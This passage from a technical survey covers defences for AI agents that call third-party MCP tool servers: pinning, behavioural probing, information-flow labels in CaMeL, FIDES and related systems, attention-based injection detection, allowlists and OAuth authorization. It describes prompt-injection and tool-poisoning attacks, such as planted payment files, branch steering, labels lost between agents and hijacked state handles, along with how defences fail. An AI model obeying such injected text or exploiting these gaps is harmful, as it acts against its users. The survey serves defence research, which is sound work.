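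Hosts can pin more than definitions. Kraishan recommends that clients record the host address of a remote server and the fingerprint of an installed package, and tell the user if either changes. Pinning the package would have blocked the update to postmark-mcp. The host would also have to pin the version of every dependency to prevent the changed error messages that Chen and colleagues saw. Pinning a remote server's address does not stop the provider from replacing the program behind it.

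A strict rule also takes up users' attention. If about a third of tools eventually change their definitions, and almost every change is harmless, users will get used to approving changes. The approval prompt is more useful if it shows exactly which words changed. Users can then approve a corrected date format in a few seconds and easily spot a new sentence about another provider's mail tool.

### Checking behaviour with ProbeID

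ProbeID tests whether a tool still responds as it did when the host approved it. Chen and colleagues designed it partly to tell a genuine tool from lookalikes with the same description, but it can also check a single server running under a familiar name.

At admission, the host generates up to 512 valid requests, called probes, and stores the trusted tool's answers. It ignores fields that normally vary, such as timestamps. Before relying on the tool later, it sends a secret selection of the same probes and scores each new answer from 0, for identical, to 1, for completely different. With *m* probes and scores *dᵢ*, the host accepts the tool if

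*(1/m) Σ dᵢ ≤ s + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)*

Here *s* is how much the trusted tool's answers differed from each other at admission, and *δ* is the tolerated chance of error, which the researchers set at 5%. For a tool with perfectly repeatable answers, the limit is 0.06 with 512 probes and 0.51 with seven, so with seven probes the tool could get three completely wrong and still pass.

Chen and colleagues tried this on 16 tasks from an agent benchmark. The tasks used four servers, covering mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. In half the set-ups, they replaced the genuine servers with altered ones whose descriptions were identical. They then repeated the agent's calls on the genuine servers and counted a value as wrong if the genuine server would not have returned it.

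| Set-up | Calls compared | Wrong values | Tasks with a wrong value | Calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine servers, no check | 1,388 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| Genuine servers, ProbeID | 1,347 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| Altered servers, no check | 1,476 | 93 (6.3%) | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Altered servers, ProbeID | 1,159 | 20 (1.7%) | 9 of 16 | 102 |

The fall from 15 tasks to 9 is an improvement, because it counts tasks in which the agent received at least one wrong value. The benchmark's task success score was 100% in all four set-ups, including the one in which nearly every task contained a wrong value. That score is weak evidence because the same model acted as agent and judge, but a user who checked only whether the agent seemed to finish would have had no warning. Two further runs of each set-up gave the same counts of affected tasks.

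All the wrong values that went undetected came from two tools. One calculates with matrices that the user has already created, but the probes referred to matrices that did not exist, so the genuine and altered servers returned the same error. The other converts batches of units, and ProbeID could generate only seven different probes for it, none of which tested the altered conversions. Repeating the same probes would not have helped with either tool.

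ProbeID needed many calls to check the servers. On the genuine ones, it made 135,111 probe calls to reach 269 verdicts, or about 502 per verdict. A simpler version checks only whether answers match exactly and uses at most 32 probes. It did about as well on the altered servers, leaving 22 wrong values in 8 tasks, with 8,412 probe calls instead of 126,428. Even so, on the genuine servers it sent about six probes for each call the agent made for its own work. Recording the trusted answers had taken another 76,174 calls, and calibrating the simpler version took the same number again. Chen and colleagues chose these settings after seeing earlier results from the same tasks, so its performance elsewhere is less certain.

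On the real servers from the 77-day study, the simpler version did less well, refusing only three of the seven tools that had changed. Three of the four it accepted had only one recorded probe, which is too few for the test to refuse any tool. Rare changes are also hard to detect. In a separate trial, the full method accepted 14 of 22 locally run tools after a change that affected one input in twenty.

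Like pinning, ProbeID depends on the server being trustworthy at the start, because answers recorded from a compromised server become the standard for later checks. It would also have missed the postmark-mcp theft, because the server's replies stayed the same while copies of the emails went elsewhere. Probing a tool means running it, so to test an email tool, a host needs a sandbox or a trial mode that sends nothing. The method suits calculators and converters best. Correct answers from a weather or calendar server change all the time, so a difference from last month's answer is not evidence of a fault.

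### How often to check again

A host can compare definitions every time it fetches them, because computing a fingerprint takes almost no work. It needs to schedule checks that take more work, such as a scan by a language model, a human review or a set of probes.

A limited budget spent on the servers that have changed before may miss most of the servers that change later. Bharti tested this policy by ranking servers on their changes in an early period and selecting the top 5%. That group included only about 20% of the known servers whose registry descriptions later changed, or about 10% when servers that joined the registry after the ranking are also counted.

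Past changes predict future ones. In Bharti's data, 13.8% of servers that changed their description in the first half of the period also changed it in the second, compared with 2.8% of the others. But only 5% of servers changed theirs in the first half, so a 5% budget covers all of them, and a ranking by history cannot order the rest. About half of the servers that changed later were new arrivals, which such a ranking cannot include.

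Kraishan found that servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding in a code scan, perhaps because hurried developers produce both. A reviewer looking for weak code could therefore reasonably use the same change history to decide which servers to examine first, while still checking the rest for changes.

Bharti recommends both re-scanning a description as soon as its fingerprint changes, which for the whole registry meant about 39 descriptions a day, and re-scanning the full catalogue at a fixed interval. With roughly 19,000 servers, a weekly round takes about 2,700 checks a day and a monthly one about 630. A missed change can go unexamined for at most one interval, and on average for half of one. A monthly round would therefore reach a case like postmark-mcp about two weeks late on average.

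Expiry dates are a poor way to catch outdated verdicts. In the scanner that Bharti runs, 747 of 18,543 stored verdicts concerned descriptions that providers had since replaced, and only 13 of those had passed their expiry date. About half of the 747 were already out of date when the scanner issued them because it was reading an old copy of the registry, so re-checking more often with the same copy would not have fixed them.

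These figures cover registry descriptions, and nobody has published a comparable schedule for tool behaviour. Obvious reasons to probe a tool again include a new version, a reinstallation or a move to another host. The documentation tool that drifted for 55 days had none of these, so a host also needs to check at regular intervals, and more often where a wrong answer would do more harm. Regular checks can still miss a server that behaves well for a set number of calls and then starts misbehaving, a pattern that *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) studied. To catch that, the host has to examine results as the agent uses them.

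## Tracking where text in the context came from

Content provenance covers where a particular piece of text came from, whereas server provenance covers who publishes the server and which version is running. One reply can contain text from several sources. For example, a genuine, unchanged calendar server may return an event whose title the user wrote, whose time a colleague chose and whose description came from a stranger. If the host records the source of each piece, it can treat the stranger's words differently from the user's, even though both arrive from the same server.

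### Marking outside text

The simplest way to use a record of where text came from is to show it to the model. The host can put outside text between markers or encode it so that it looks different from the rest of the context, a technique called spotlighting. The host can also repeat the user's task after the outside text, so that the model reads the task last.

These measures are easy to add to an existing agent, but they generally rely on behaviour the model has learned and give no hard guarantee (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). Training a model to rank its sources has the same weakness. Dehghantanha concludes that strict delimiters and separate roles help but are not yet reliable.

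Defences without firm guarantees look weakest when attackers adapt to them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that tested source ranking combined with StruQ, a method that trains models to separate instructions from data. Adaptive attacks succeeded 100% of the time, and 12 other defences without firm guarantees were about as easy to defeat.

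### Labels and the rule for combining them

Information flow control attaches a label to every value. Ordinary software outside the model stores and checks the labels, so no wording in the text can change them. A label usually has two parts. Integrity records whether an untrusted source could have influenced the value, and in the simplest scheme it is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Confidentiality records who may read the value.

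When an agent computes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, the new label is the join of the two old ones, written ⊔:

*ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)*

The join is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both. For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers that both values allow. If A, B and C may read *x*, and B, C and D may read *y*, the readers of *z* are

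*{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}*

This rule becomes restrictive with language models. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a model's output depends on everything in its context, because influence through the model cannot be traced precisely. Once the model has read one untrusted sentence, everything it writes afterwards is treated as untrusted, including its next tool call.

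The host then checks labels before each action. Kolluri and colleagues use two rules:

- **Trusted action:** the host allows a call if the decision to make it, and every argument that needs to be trusted, has a trusted label.
- **Permitted flow:** the host allows data to leave if every recipient may already read it.

A tool that changes something important, such as a payment tool, must satisfy the first rule. A tool that sends data out can satisfy either rule.

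Suppose Ana asks her assistant to email her project notes and the details of Thursday's call to the call's organiser. The assistant has to get the organiser's address from a calendar server.

| Value | Source | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project notes | Ana's own files | T | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
| Call details | Calendar result | U | Ana, Ben, Dev |
| Text of the email | Notes and call details combined | T ⊔ U = U | Ana, Ben |
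| Recipient's address | Calendar result | U | Ana, Ben, Dev |

The trusted-action rule fails because the address is untrusted. If the address is Ben's, the email can still go under the permitted-flow rule, because Ben may read both ingredients. If a stranger has changed the address in the event, both rules fail, and the host blocks the email or asks Ana. The host does not need to find an instruction in the event or recognise the address as suspicious. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a related check that blocks an email because of where the address came from, without consulting a list of approved addresses.

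If Ana had typed the address herself, the first rule would allow the agent to email anyone she chose, but only if the model had not read the calendar text. If the model has read it, the decision to send the email is untrusted too. An agent that uses labels therefore needs a way to work with outside text without reading it.

### How AgentDojo scores a defence

Researchers have tested most of these designs on AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel agency, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. The attacker pursues its own goals, such as sending money to a different account, by planting text in data that the agent will read. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 attack cases.

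AgentDojo uses code to check the simulated accounts afterwards and see whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge. Its injections are in the data that tools return, so AgentDojo mainly represents honest servers that relay hostile text, rather than servers with poisoned tool descriptions.

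### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, which develops Simon Willison's 2023 idea of using two models. A privileged model plans the tool calls but never reads outside text, while a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the procedure, as does *CaMeLoT* (2026).

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a Python program that sets out which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions.
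2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool result in a variable. The privileged model does not see the contents.
3. If the program needs to make sense of outside text, for example to find an address in an email, it passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value.
4. The interpreter tracks which data each value depends on and tags it accordingly.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a security policy, and refuses any call that the policy forbids.

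The first two steps set the plan before any outside text arrives. A malicious email can influence which planned branches the program takes, but it cannot add a step to the plan. The last two steps deal with attacks that change only the data in the plan, such as the recipient of a payment.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without the policy checks in the fifth step. Some runs with attacks did not finish, and the last column excludes them.

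| Model and set-up | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no policy checks | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| MiMo-v2.5, no policy checks | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| GPT-5.2, policy checks | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policy checks | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The fixed plan stopped nearly all the attacks on its own, and the policy checks stopped the rest but almost halved the number of completed tasks. Part of the plan's success comes from the benchmark, because in about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool call or file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, an attack that needs to send money fails if the user only asked for a summary of recent transactions.

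Two attacks of this supposedly easy kind still succeeded when the checks were off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program that went through the file and called whichever tool each instruction required. The program never changed, but the file's author could control which tools it called.

The drop in completed tasks also appears on the full benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL let none of the 629 attacks succeed but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. SecureClaw's own system, which keeps the usual loop of one tool call after another, completed 59 tasks with a low attack success rate.

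### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues introduced in 2025, also keeps the usual loop, in which the model picks one action at a time. The host hides only the text that would make the context's label more restrictive.

1. The host labels the user's message as trusted. Software wrapped around each tool labels the separate fields of a result, so an email's date can be trusted while its body is untrusted.
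2. The host compares each field's label with the label of the context. If the field is no more restrictive, the model reads it. Otherwise, the host stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or ask a quarantined model a question about it and receive the answer in a new variable.
4. If the model needs to read the text itself, it can open the variable. The context then takes on the untrusted label, which restricts later tool calls.
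5. The host checks the labels on every tool call and runs only those that satisfy the policy.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to look through three emails and put any requested meeting in the calendar. The model's next step depends on whether the emails contain a request. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no, so a hostile email can influence the plan by only one bit, which a policy may allow. A second query extracts the date and guests, which go to the calendar tool in a variable. The email can still cause an unwanted meeting, but it can't lead the model to forward the user's mail. Costa and colleagues did not use this yes-or-no restriction in their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it.

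The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed in those tests when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In total, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with them on. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues inspected these and found that the scoring was wrong.

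FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks because many of the travel tools were allowed to run on untrusted input anyway, and GPT-4o handled variables poorly. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before answering, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Stronger models probably further reduce the performance lost to poor variable handling.

The zero depends on correct labels. The researchers could supply them because they knew which fields the AgentDojo attacks targeted, and they marked every such field as untrusted. The result therefore shows that enforcement works when the host knows where hostile text can appear. A host connecting to an unfamiliar provider doesn't know this and would have to mark nearly everything from the server as untrusted.

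### The 2026 successors

Kolluri and colleagues, a Microsoft team that includes several of FIDES's designers, argue that the earlier comparisons were unfair because the defended agent had to finish tasks alone, while the ordinary agent's actions would, in practice, need a person's approval. The team therefore counted the tasks an agent could complete without any approvals, assuming that the ordinary agent would ask before every consequential action.

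The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. The model must justify opening a variable before it does so, and it can ask the user to endorse a piece of text, meaning to declare it trusted. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

With the model o3-mini, the shares of AgentDojo tasks completed without any approval were:

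- 24.3% for an ordinary agent
- 35.5% for an ordinary agent with label checks
- 50.1% for FIDES
- 59.1% for Prudentia

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across the tasks it completed and FIDES about 37, although FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%). The researchers simulated these approvals and assumed that people would always decide correctly. Endorsement makes a mistake more serious, because a user who endorses a hostile to-do list approves all ten actions at once.

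On WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack against it succeeded. Between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks hijacked the ordinary agent, depending on the model and the site. But WASP's user tasks are posting a comment or upvoting a post, which an agent can do without reading anything untrusted.

Garby and colleagues studied a different weakness, gaps in the label tracking itself. In one example, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that step, so CaMeL never updates the variable's label. The label stays public even though the variable now reveals that the balance is high. They also found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into a longer piece of text.

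The Randori agent runs in a small programming language that carries labels through every operation. A computer-checked proof shows that secrets cannot affect public outputs, except through whether a program finishes. On the banking tasks, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 31 with MiMo-v2.5, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its checks on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The comparison somewhat favours Randori, which enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies. The completion rates are also uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, because there were only 16 different tasks.

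In Randori, the model can also endorse outside data, but it has to write the endorsement into the plan before it sees any of that data. Without the ability to endorse data, MiMo-v2.5 completed 26 runs instead of 31.

Other designs face the same trade-off. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also builds label checks into a programming language, and lets a model that has read untrusted text keep calling any tools the labels still permit. According to Garby and colleagues, it resisted all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, but turning on its policies reduced completed tasks from 15 of 21 to 8. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

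Two further projects extend labels over time. *SPA* (2026) applies information flow control across several requests in one session. CaMeL's policies are local in time, so *CaMeLoT* adds a logic for stating rules about sequences of actions.

### Labels lost between agents

When one agent delegates part of a task to another, the label recording where text came from can be lost. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2 without extra policies. The user asked the first agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A second agent fetched the records from a database. The database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

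Neither of these agents changed its plan, but the first agent put the summary into a written request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated everything in that request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the injection as an instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the outsider.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, preserves the labels by sending the trusted instruction and the untrusted data through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The gain over separate CaMeL agents is small, but the demonstration shows that those agents are still vulnerable. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

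A provider may also run its own agent behind a tool. The host can label what the tool returns as untrusted, but it cannot confirm that the provider's agent kept the labels on what the host sent.

### Finding the instruction behind an action

FIDES, Prudentia and CaMeL all assume that tools are trustworthy. Their planning models read tool descriptions directly, so a poisoned description would reach the planner with a trusted label. Kolluri and colleagues put tool poisoning outside the scope of all three systems. This is a serious omission when third parties provide the tools, although a host can reduce the risk by reviewing and pinning tool descriptions.

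Gao and colleagues' system, AttnLocate, waits until the model proposes a tool call, then works backward to find the passage in the context that guided it. It treats tool descriptions and tool results the same way.

1. It reads the model's attention values, numbers that indicate how strongly each token of the output draws on each token of the context. It averages these within each layer of the model and gives most weight to layers about two thirds of the way up.
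2. It keeps only the values that connect the proposed call to outside text.
3. A small neural network, adapted from those that find objects in images, looks for a continuous passage with the pattern typical of an instruction the model is following. It may conclude that there is none.
4. The system looks up which provider supplied the passage.
5. It raises an alarm if that provider's authority is lower than the action requires.

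Attention is a noisy measure of a token's influence, because models also give high attention to tokens that don't affect the decision. Training the detector to ignore these tokens made a large difference. Without that training, it wrongly flagged 41.7% of harmless cases in one test.

Gao and colleagues tested the finished system on poisoned descriptions from MCPTox and hostile tool results from another benchmark, InjecAgent. On average, it caught 93.4% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless cases. To measure how precisely it located the malicious instruction, they divided the overlap between the marked passage and the true one by the total length the two covered. The average was 0.743, roughly the score for marking 100 tokens and getting 85 right when the true instruction is 100 tokens long.

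This is much better than scanning text for suspicious content. On one model, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, AttnLocate caught 92.7% of attacks with a 5.6% false alarm rate, while the scanner LLM-Guard caught 51.3% with a 37.4% false alarm rate. But if attacks are rare, a false positive rate of 6.7% means that most alarms are false. If one call in a thousand were hijacked, 100,000 calls would produce about 93 correct alarms and 6,700 false ones. A host could reasonably use such an alarm to ask the user to confirm an occasional payment, but not to interrupt every calendar lookup.

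The detector also became less accurate as the context grew, catching 97% of attacks in contexts of up to 256 tokens and 86% in those over 2,048. Real contexts are often far longer, and in AgentDojo the tool descriptions alone can take up 4,000 tokens. The researchers tested small open models and, in the main tests, trained a separate detector for each combination of model and benchmark. A detector trained on one model still worked on others, though less accurately. The attacks came from existing benchmarks, so nobody has shown how the detector performs against an attacker trying to evade it.

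AttnLocate also needs access to the model's internal values. A company that runs its own model has this access, but a host that reaches a model over the internet usually does not and would depend on the model's supplier to offer the check.

### When labels spread until little is allowed

The most common objection to labels is that they accumulate. An agent reads one web page, its context becomes untrusted, and the host then refuses almost everything useful. In the FIDES tests, the ordinary agent went from completing 93.3% of Slack tasks to 20.0% once the host enforced label checks.

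The best-tested way to reduce that loss is to keep untrusted text in variables, which recovered more than a third of it. Finer labels also help, since a host that labels each field of an email separately can show the model the trusted fields. Costa and colleagues mention another method, which identifies the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, so that it does not inherit labels from the others. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing strict labels with estimates of how much information from each source ends up in each output.

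Of these replies, variables and finer labels preserve the guarantee, but an estimate does not, because an attacker may find a case in which it is wrong. FIDES's option of letting short answers through has a similar problem. Garby and colleagues object that, on any given run, a reviewer cannot tell whether a permitted answer is harmless or a leak.

### When outside text has to shape the plan

For some tasks, an agent cannot fix its plan in advance because the steps are in the outside text. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's 97 tasks by whether the right actions depend on what the tools return. Their percentages imply that this is true of about 20 tasks, including 5% of those in the workspace setting and over 40% in banking and Slack. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that deliberately includes helpful third-party instructions. Tool servers routinely send such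 instructions too, for instance in error messages.

One response is to plan for every likely situation in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model writes a complete plan before seeing the screen, including what to do if, say, a cookie notice appears. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the restriction.

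An attacker can still choose which branch of the plan the agent takes. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement leads the agent to click through to a malicious site. The agent is following its plan exactly, because the plan includes a step for dealing with cookie notices.

The other response is endorsement, in which a person approves particular text as a guide for the agent, or the plan includes that approval. It suits a task such as "follow the steps in this document", where the user has already chosen the document. It works less well when the agent finds the document, because the user then has to judge text they have never seen, perhaps many times a day.

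### When the label is correct and the content is false

A label records where text came from, but not whether it is true. In the two attacks that succeeded against Randori, the user asked the agent to pay a bill using the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Blocking all payments that depend on a file would have stopped both attacks, but it would also have stopped the agent from paying the genuine bill.

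The CaMeL paper reports the same case among the system's few failures and places it outside the threats CaMeL was meant to cover. Such cases recur in several independently built systems, which Garby and colleagues see as a limit of the whole approach rather than a fault in any one design.

Quarantined models have this problem too. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile email can cause such a model to return an empty summary. The summary keeps its untrusted label and the agent calls no forbidden tool, but the user never learns what the other emails contained.

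A stricter policy could require every argument of a call to be trusted, but the agent would then complete even fewer tasks. Otherwise the host has to check the content itself. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the web page's underlying code, and using a second model to confirm the first one's observations. They then devised an attack on each check, and in both cases the attacker could influence the evidence the check relied on. For the bill in the file, it would be better to compare the account number with the one on an invoice the user has already paid, because the attacker cannot change that invoice by editing the file.

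## Permissions over tools, credentials and data

Permissions limit in advance what an agent can do, so the limits apply even when the host has misjudged a provider or a piece of text. For example, a host that can't tell whether a bill is genuine can still prevent an agent from paying more than $50 without asking.

If a calendar provider turns dishonest a month after the user approved it, the damage depends on what the user and the host allowed earlier.

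| Permission | A narrow setting | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent sees the calendar tools but no mail tools | Return false events |
| Credentials | The server's token can read one calendar | Copy that calendar |
| Outgoing data | Only a title, a time and a guest list may leave | Misuse those details |
| Local access | The server can open one folder and contact one address | Send the folder's contents to that address |
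| Approval | The user confirms each invitation | Mislead a user who does not read the prompt |

### Which tools the model can see and call

An allowlist names the tools an agent may use and rules out the rest. Software can enforce it by hiding the other tools from the model, refusing calls to them, or both. Metere's signed admission procedure, for example, refuses any call outside a closed list. An operator can also write the list into the system prompt and rely on the model to obey it.

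*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, May 2026) compared a written list with enforcement by a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools. It used a catalogue of 507 tools and 200 handwritten tasks. Each task tempted an agent to use a tool meant for a different job from its own. In one, somebody claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override its access controls and refund $5,000. The models saw 71 to 182 tools at once, unless the proxy had removed the forbidden ones. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

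| Model | No guidance | Written allowlist | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The proxy looks up the agent's role in a signed token and returns only the tools for that role. It checks again when the model calls a tool, in case that tool wasn't on the list. The zeros therefore follow from the design. The proxy took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds to prepare a tool list on a single machine.

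The other percentages are harder to interpret because Uppala's main test forced the models to call a tool. In a separate test that let the models decline, Claude Haiku 4.5, given only the written list, made no call for 99% of the requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy. But it may avoid tool calls in general, since it also completed fewer than a fifth of the legitimate requests.

Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, called a permitted tool for 71% of the requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, even behind the proxy. An allowlist prevents forbidden calls, but the model can still make pointless or harmful calls with permitted tools.

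Hiding a tool also keeps its description out of the context. If a host had offered the fact-of-the-day server only when the user wanted a fact, the server's hostile text would not have been in the context when the user sent a WhatsApp message. A poisoned description on a permitted server would still reach the model, and Uppala leaves that threat to other controls.

### What a provider's own labels can establish

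MCP's tool annotations, added in March 2025, let a provider state which tools are risky so that a host can treat those tools differently. The Model Context Protocol post on annotations describes four annotations about a tool's behaviour and the cautious assumptions that apply when a tool lacks them.

| Annotation | What it states | Assumption if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | It may change things |
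| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite | It may |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call has no further effect | Repeating it may have one |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties | It does |

The protocol does not check a tool's annotations against its code, so a dishonest provider can label a tool read-only even if it modifies data. If the host skips approval for read-only tools, it will run that tool without asking the user. Basil Hosmer, who took part in the original discussion, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers.

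Ignoring all of a provider's labels for its tools may discard useful information. A provider gains little by falsely labelling its own tool destructive, so a host can reasonably trust labels that suggest more caution and disregard those that suggest less. When a company runs internal servers and controls both their code and the host, it can reasonably rely on both kinds of label.

The maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing where a host needs a guarantee. Credentials can also provide one. If the calendar server's token gives it read-only access to the events, the company that stores them will refuse a deletion regardless of how the tool is labelled.

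### Authorization from launch to July 2026

The Model Context Protocol launched in November 2024 with no authentication or authorization in its core specification, though clients and servers could agree on their own arrangements.

In March 2025, the Model Context Protocol gained an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1. OAuth is a standard that lets users give a program limited access to their account on another service without sharing the password. The program receives a token, a string that it sends with each request. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files.

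The June 2025 Model Context Protocol revision made tool servers responsible for checking tokens and gave clients a way to find the separate authorization server that issues them. It also required clients to name the server each token is for, to prevent malicious servers from obtaining tokens meant for other servers. In November 2025, the protocol added a way to request more scopes as an agent needs them.

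The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol added issuer checks and removed sessions. It also requires clients to store their credentials separately for each authorization server and never reuse them with another (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). New versions take time to spread. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November 2025 version.

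Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorization optional. Its rules apply to servers reached over the web, while a local server normally takes its credentials from settings on the user's machine. A local server with a powerful key can therefore do whatever the key permits without the protocol's consent requests.

Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) reports a study by Zhou and colleagues that found 7,973 live remote servers, 40.55% of which exposed tools without authentication. Some of the unauthenticated servers may be public weather or documentation services with little to protect, so the figure is not a count of vulnerable servers. A login requirement, like other access checks, protects the server rather than the agent.

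### Tokens for one server, and issuer checks

When an agent first connects to a protected calendar server, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, points to its authorization server and, in most cases, lists the scopes it needs.
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The request names the calendar server as the only intended recipient of the token.
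3. The user approves, and the browser returns a temporary code to the client.
4. The client checks which authorization server the code came from, then exchanges it there for a token.
5. The client sends the token with every request, and the calendar server confirms that the token is valid for that server.

The Agentic AI Foundation compares the authorization server to a passport office and the tool server to a bouncer who checks the passport at the door.

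Naming the recipient in each token protects the user's other accounts. If any server accepted any token, a dishonest weather provider could use the token it received to read the user's mail. When tokens name their recipient, the mail server rejects a token meant for the weather server.

A tool server must not forward the client's token to another company's service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to obtain a separate token for that service. The restriction works fully only if the authorization server supports it, and it does not stop a provider from misusing its own token.

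The issuer check in the fourth step prevents a different attack. A client may use many authorization servers, and a dishonest one can trick it into handing over a code that an honest one issued. The client therefore records the name of the authorization server it is about to use, compares it character for character with the name in the reply, and stops if the two differ.

According to the Model Context Protocol security guide, the current version only recommends that authorization servers include their name. If an honest server omits its name without having announced that it would include it, the client proceeds without protection. The maintainers expect to require the name in a future version.

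### Starting with narrow scopes

A stolen token is less dangerous if it permits little and expires soon. The security guide recommends starting with low-risk scopes and adding others when the agent needs them. A calendar assistant might begin with permission to read events. The first time it tries to create one, the server rejects the request and names the missing scope, and the client asks for a new token that includes it.

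The provider decides which scopes the client requests. If the server's first refusal doesn't name any, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported. The maintainers chose this because a general-purpose client rarely knows what an unfamiliar service needs, and they rely on the user and the authorization server to narrow the request. A provider can therefore ask for far more than its tools require, and an inattentive user may agree.

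Companies can move this decision away from individual employees. A Model Context Protocol extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization lets an organisation assign servers centrally, so employees have them from their first login. Administrators are better placed to compare scopes with what a job requires, but an administrator's mistake affects everyone with that job.

### State handles in place of sessions

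A server sometimes has to remember things between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. Earlier versions of MCP let the server attach this data to a session, identified by a number outside the conversation. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) says this worked badly because clients handled sessions differently. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, while most desktop clients kept one until the user closed the application. The provider could not predict whether a basket would disappear after one call or be shared by every conversation in the application.

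Under the July 2026 version, the server creates the basket and returns an identifier called a handle, such as `bsk_a1b2c3`. The model includes the handle in later calls to add items or check out. Several agents can share one basket while each uses its own browser, which was not possible with a single session.

The handle now appears in the context and the chat history, where other text can influence how the model uses it. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that an attacker who reads or plants a handle through prompt injection holds a valid credential. This is true only if the server has no login or doesn't check who owns the handle.

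MCP's rules forbid servers that use authorization from accepting a handle as proof of identity. The security guide recommends storing each basket under both the user's identity and the handle, so that a stranger with the right handle can't retrieve it. Alexander compares this to an online document whose address anyone may see but which only approved people can open.

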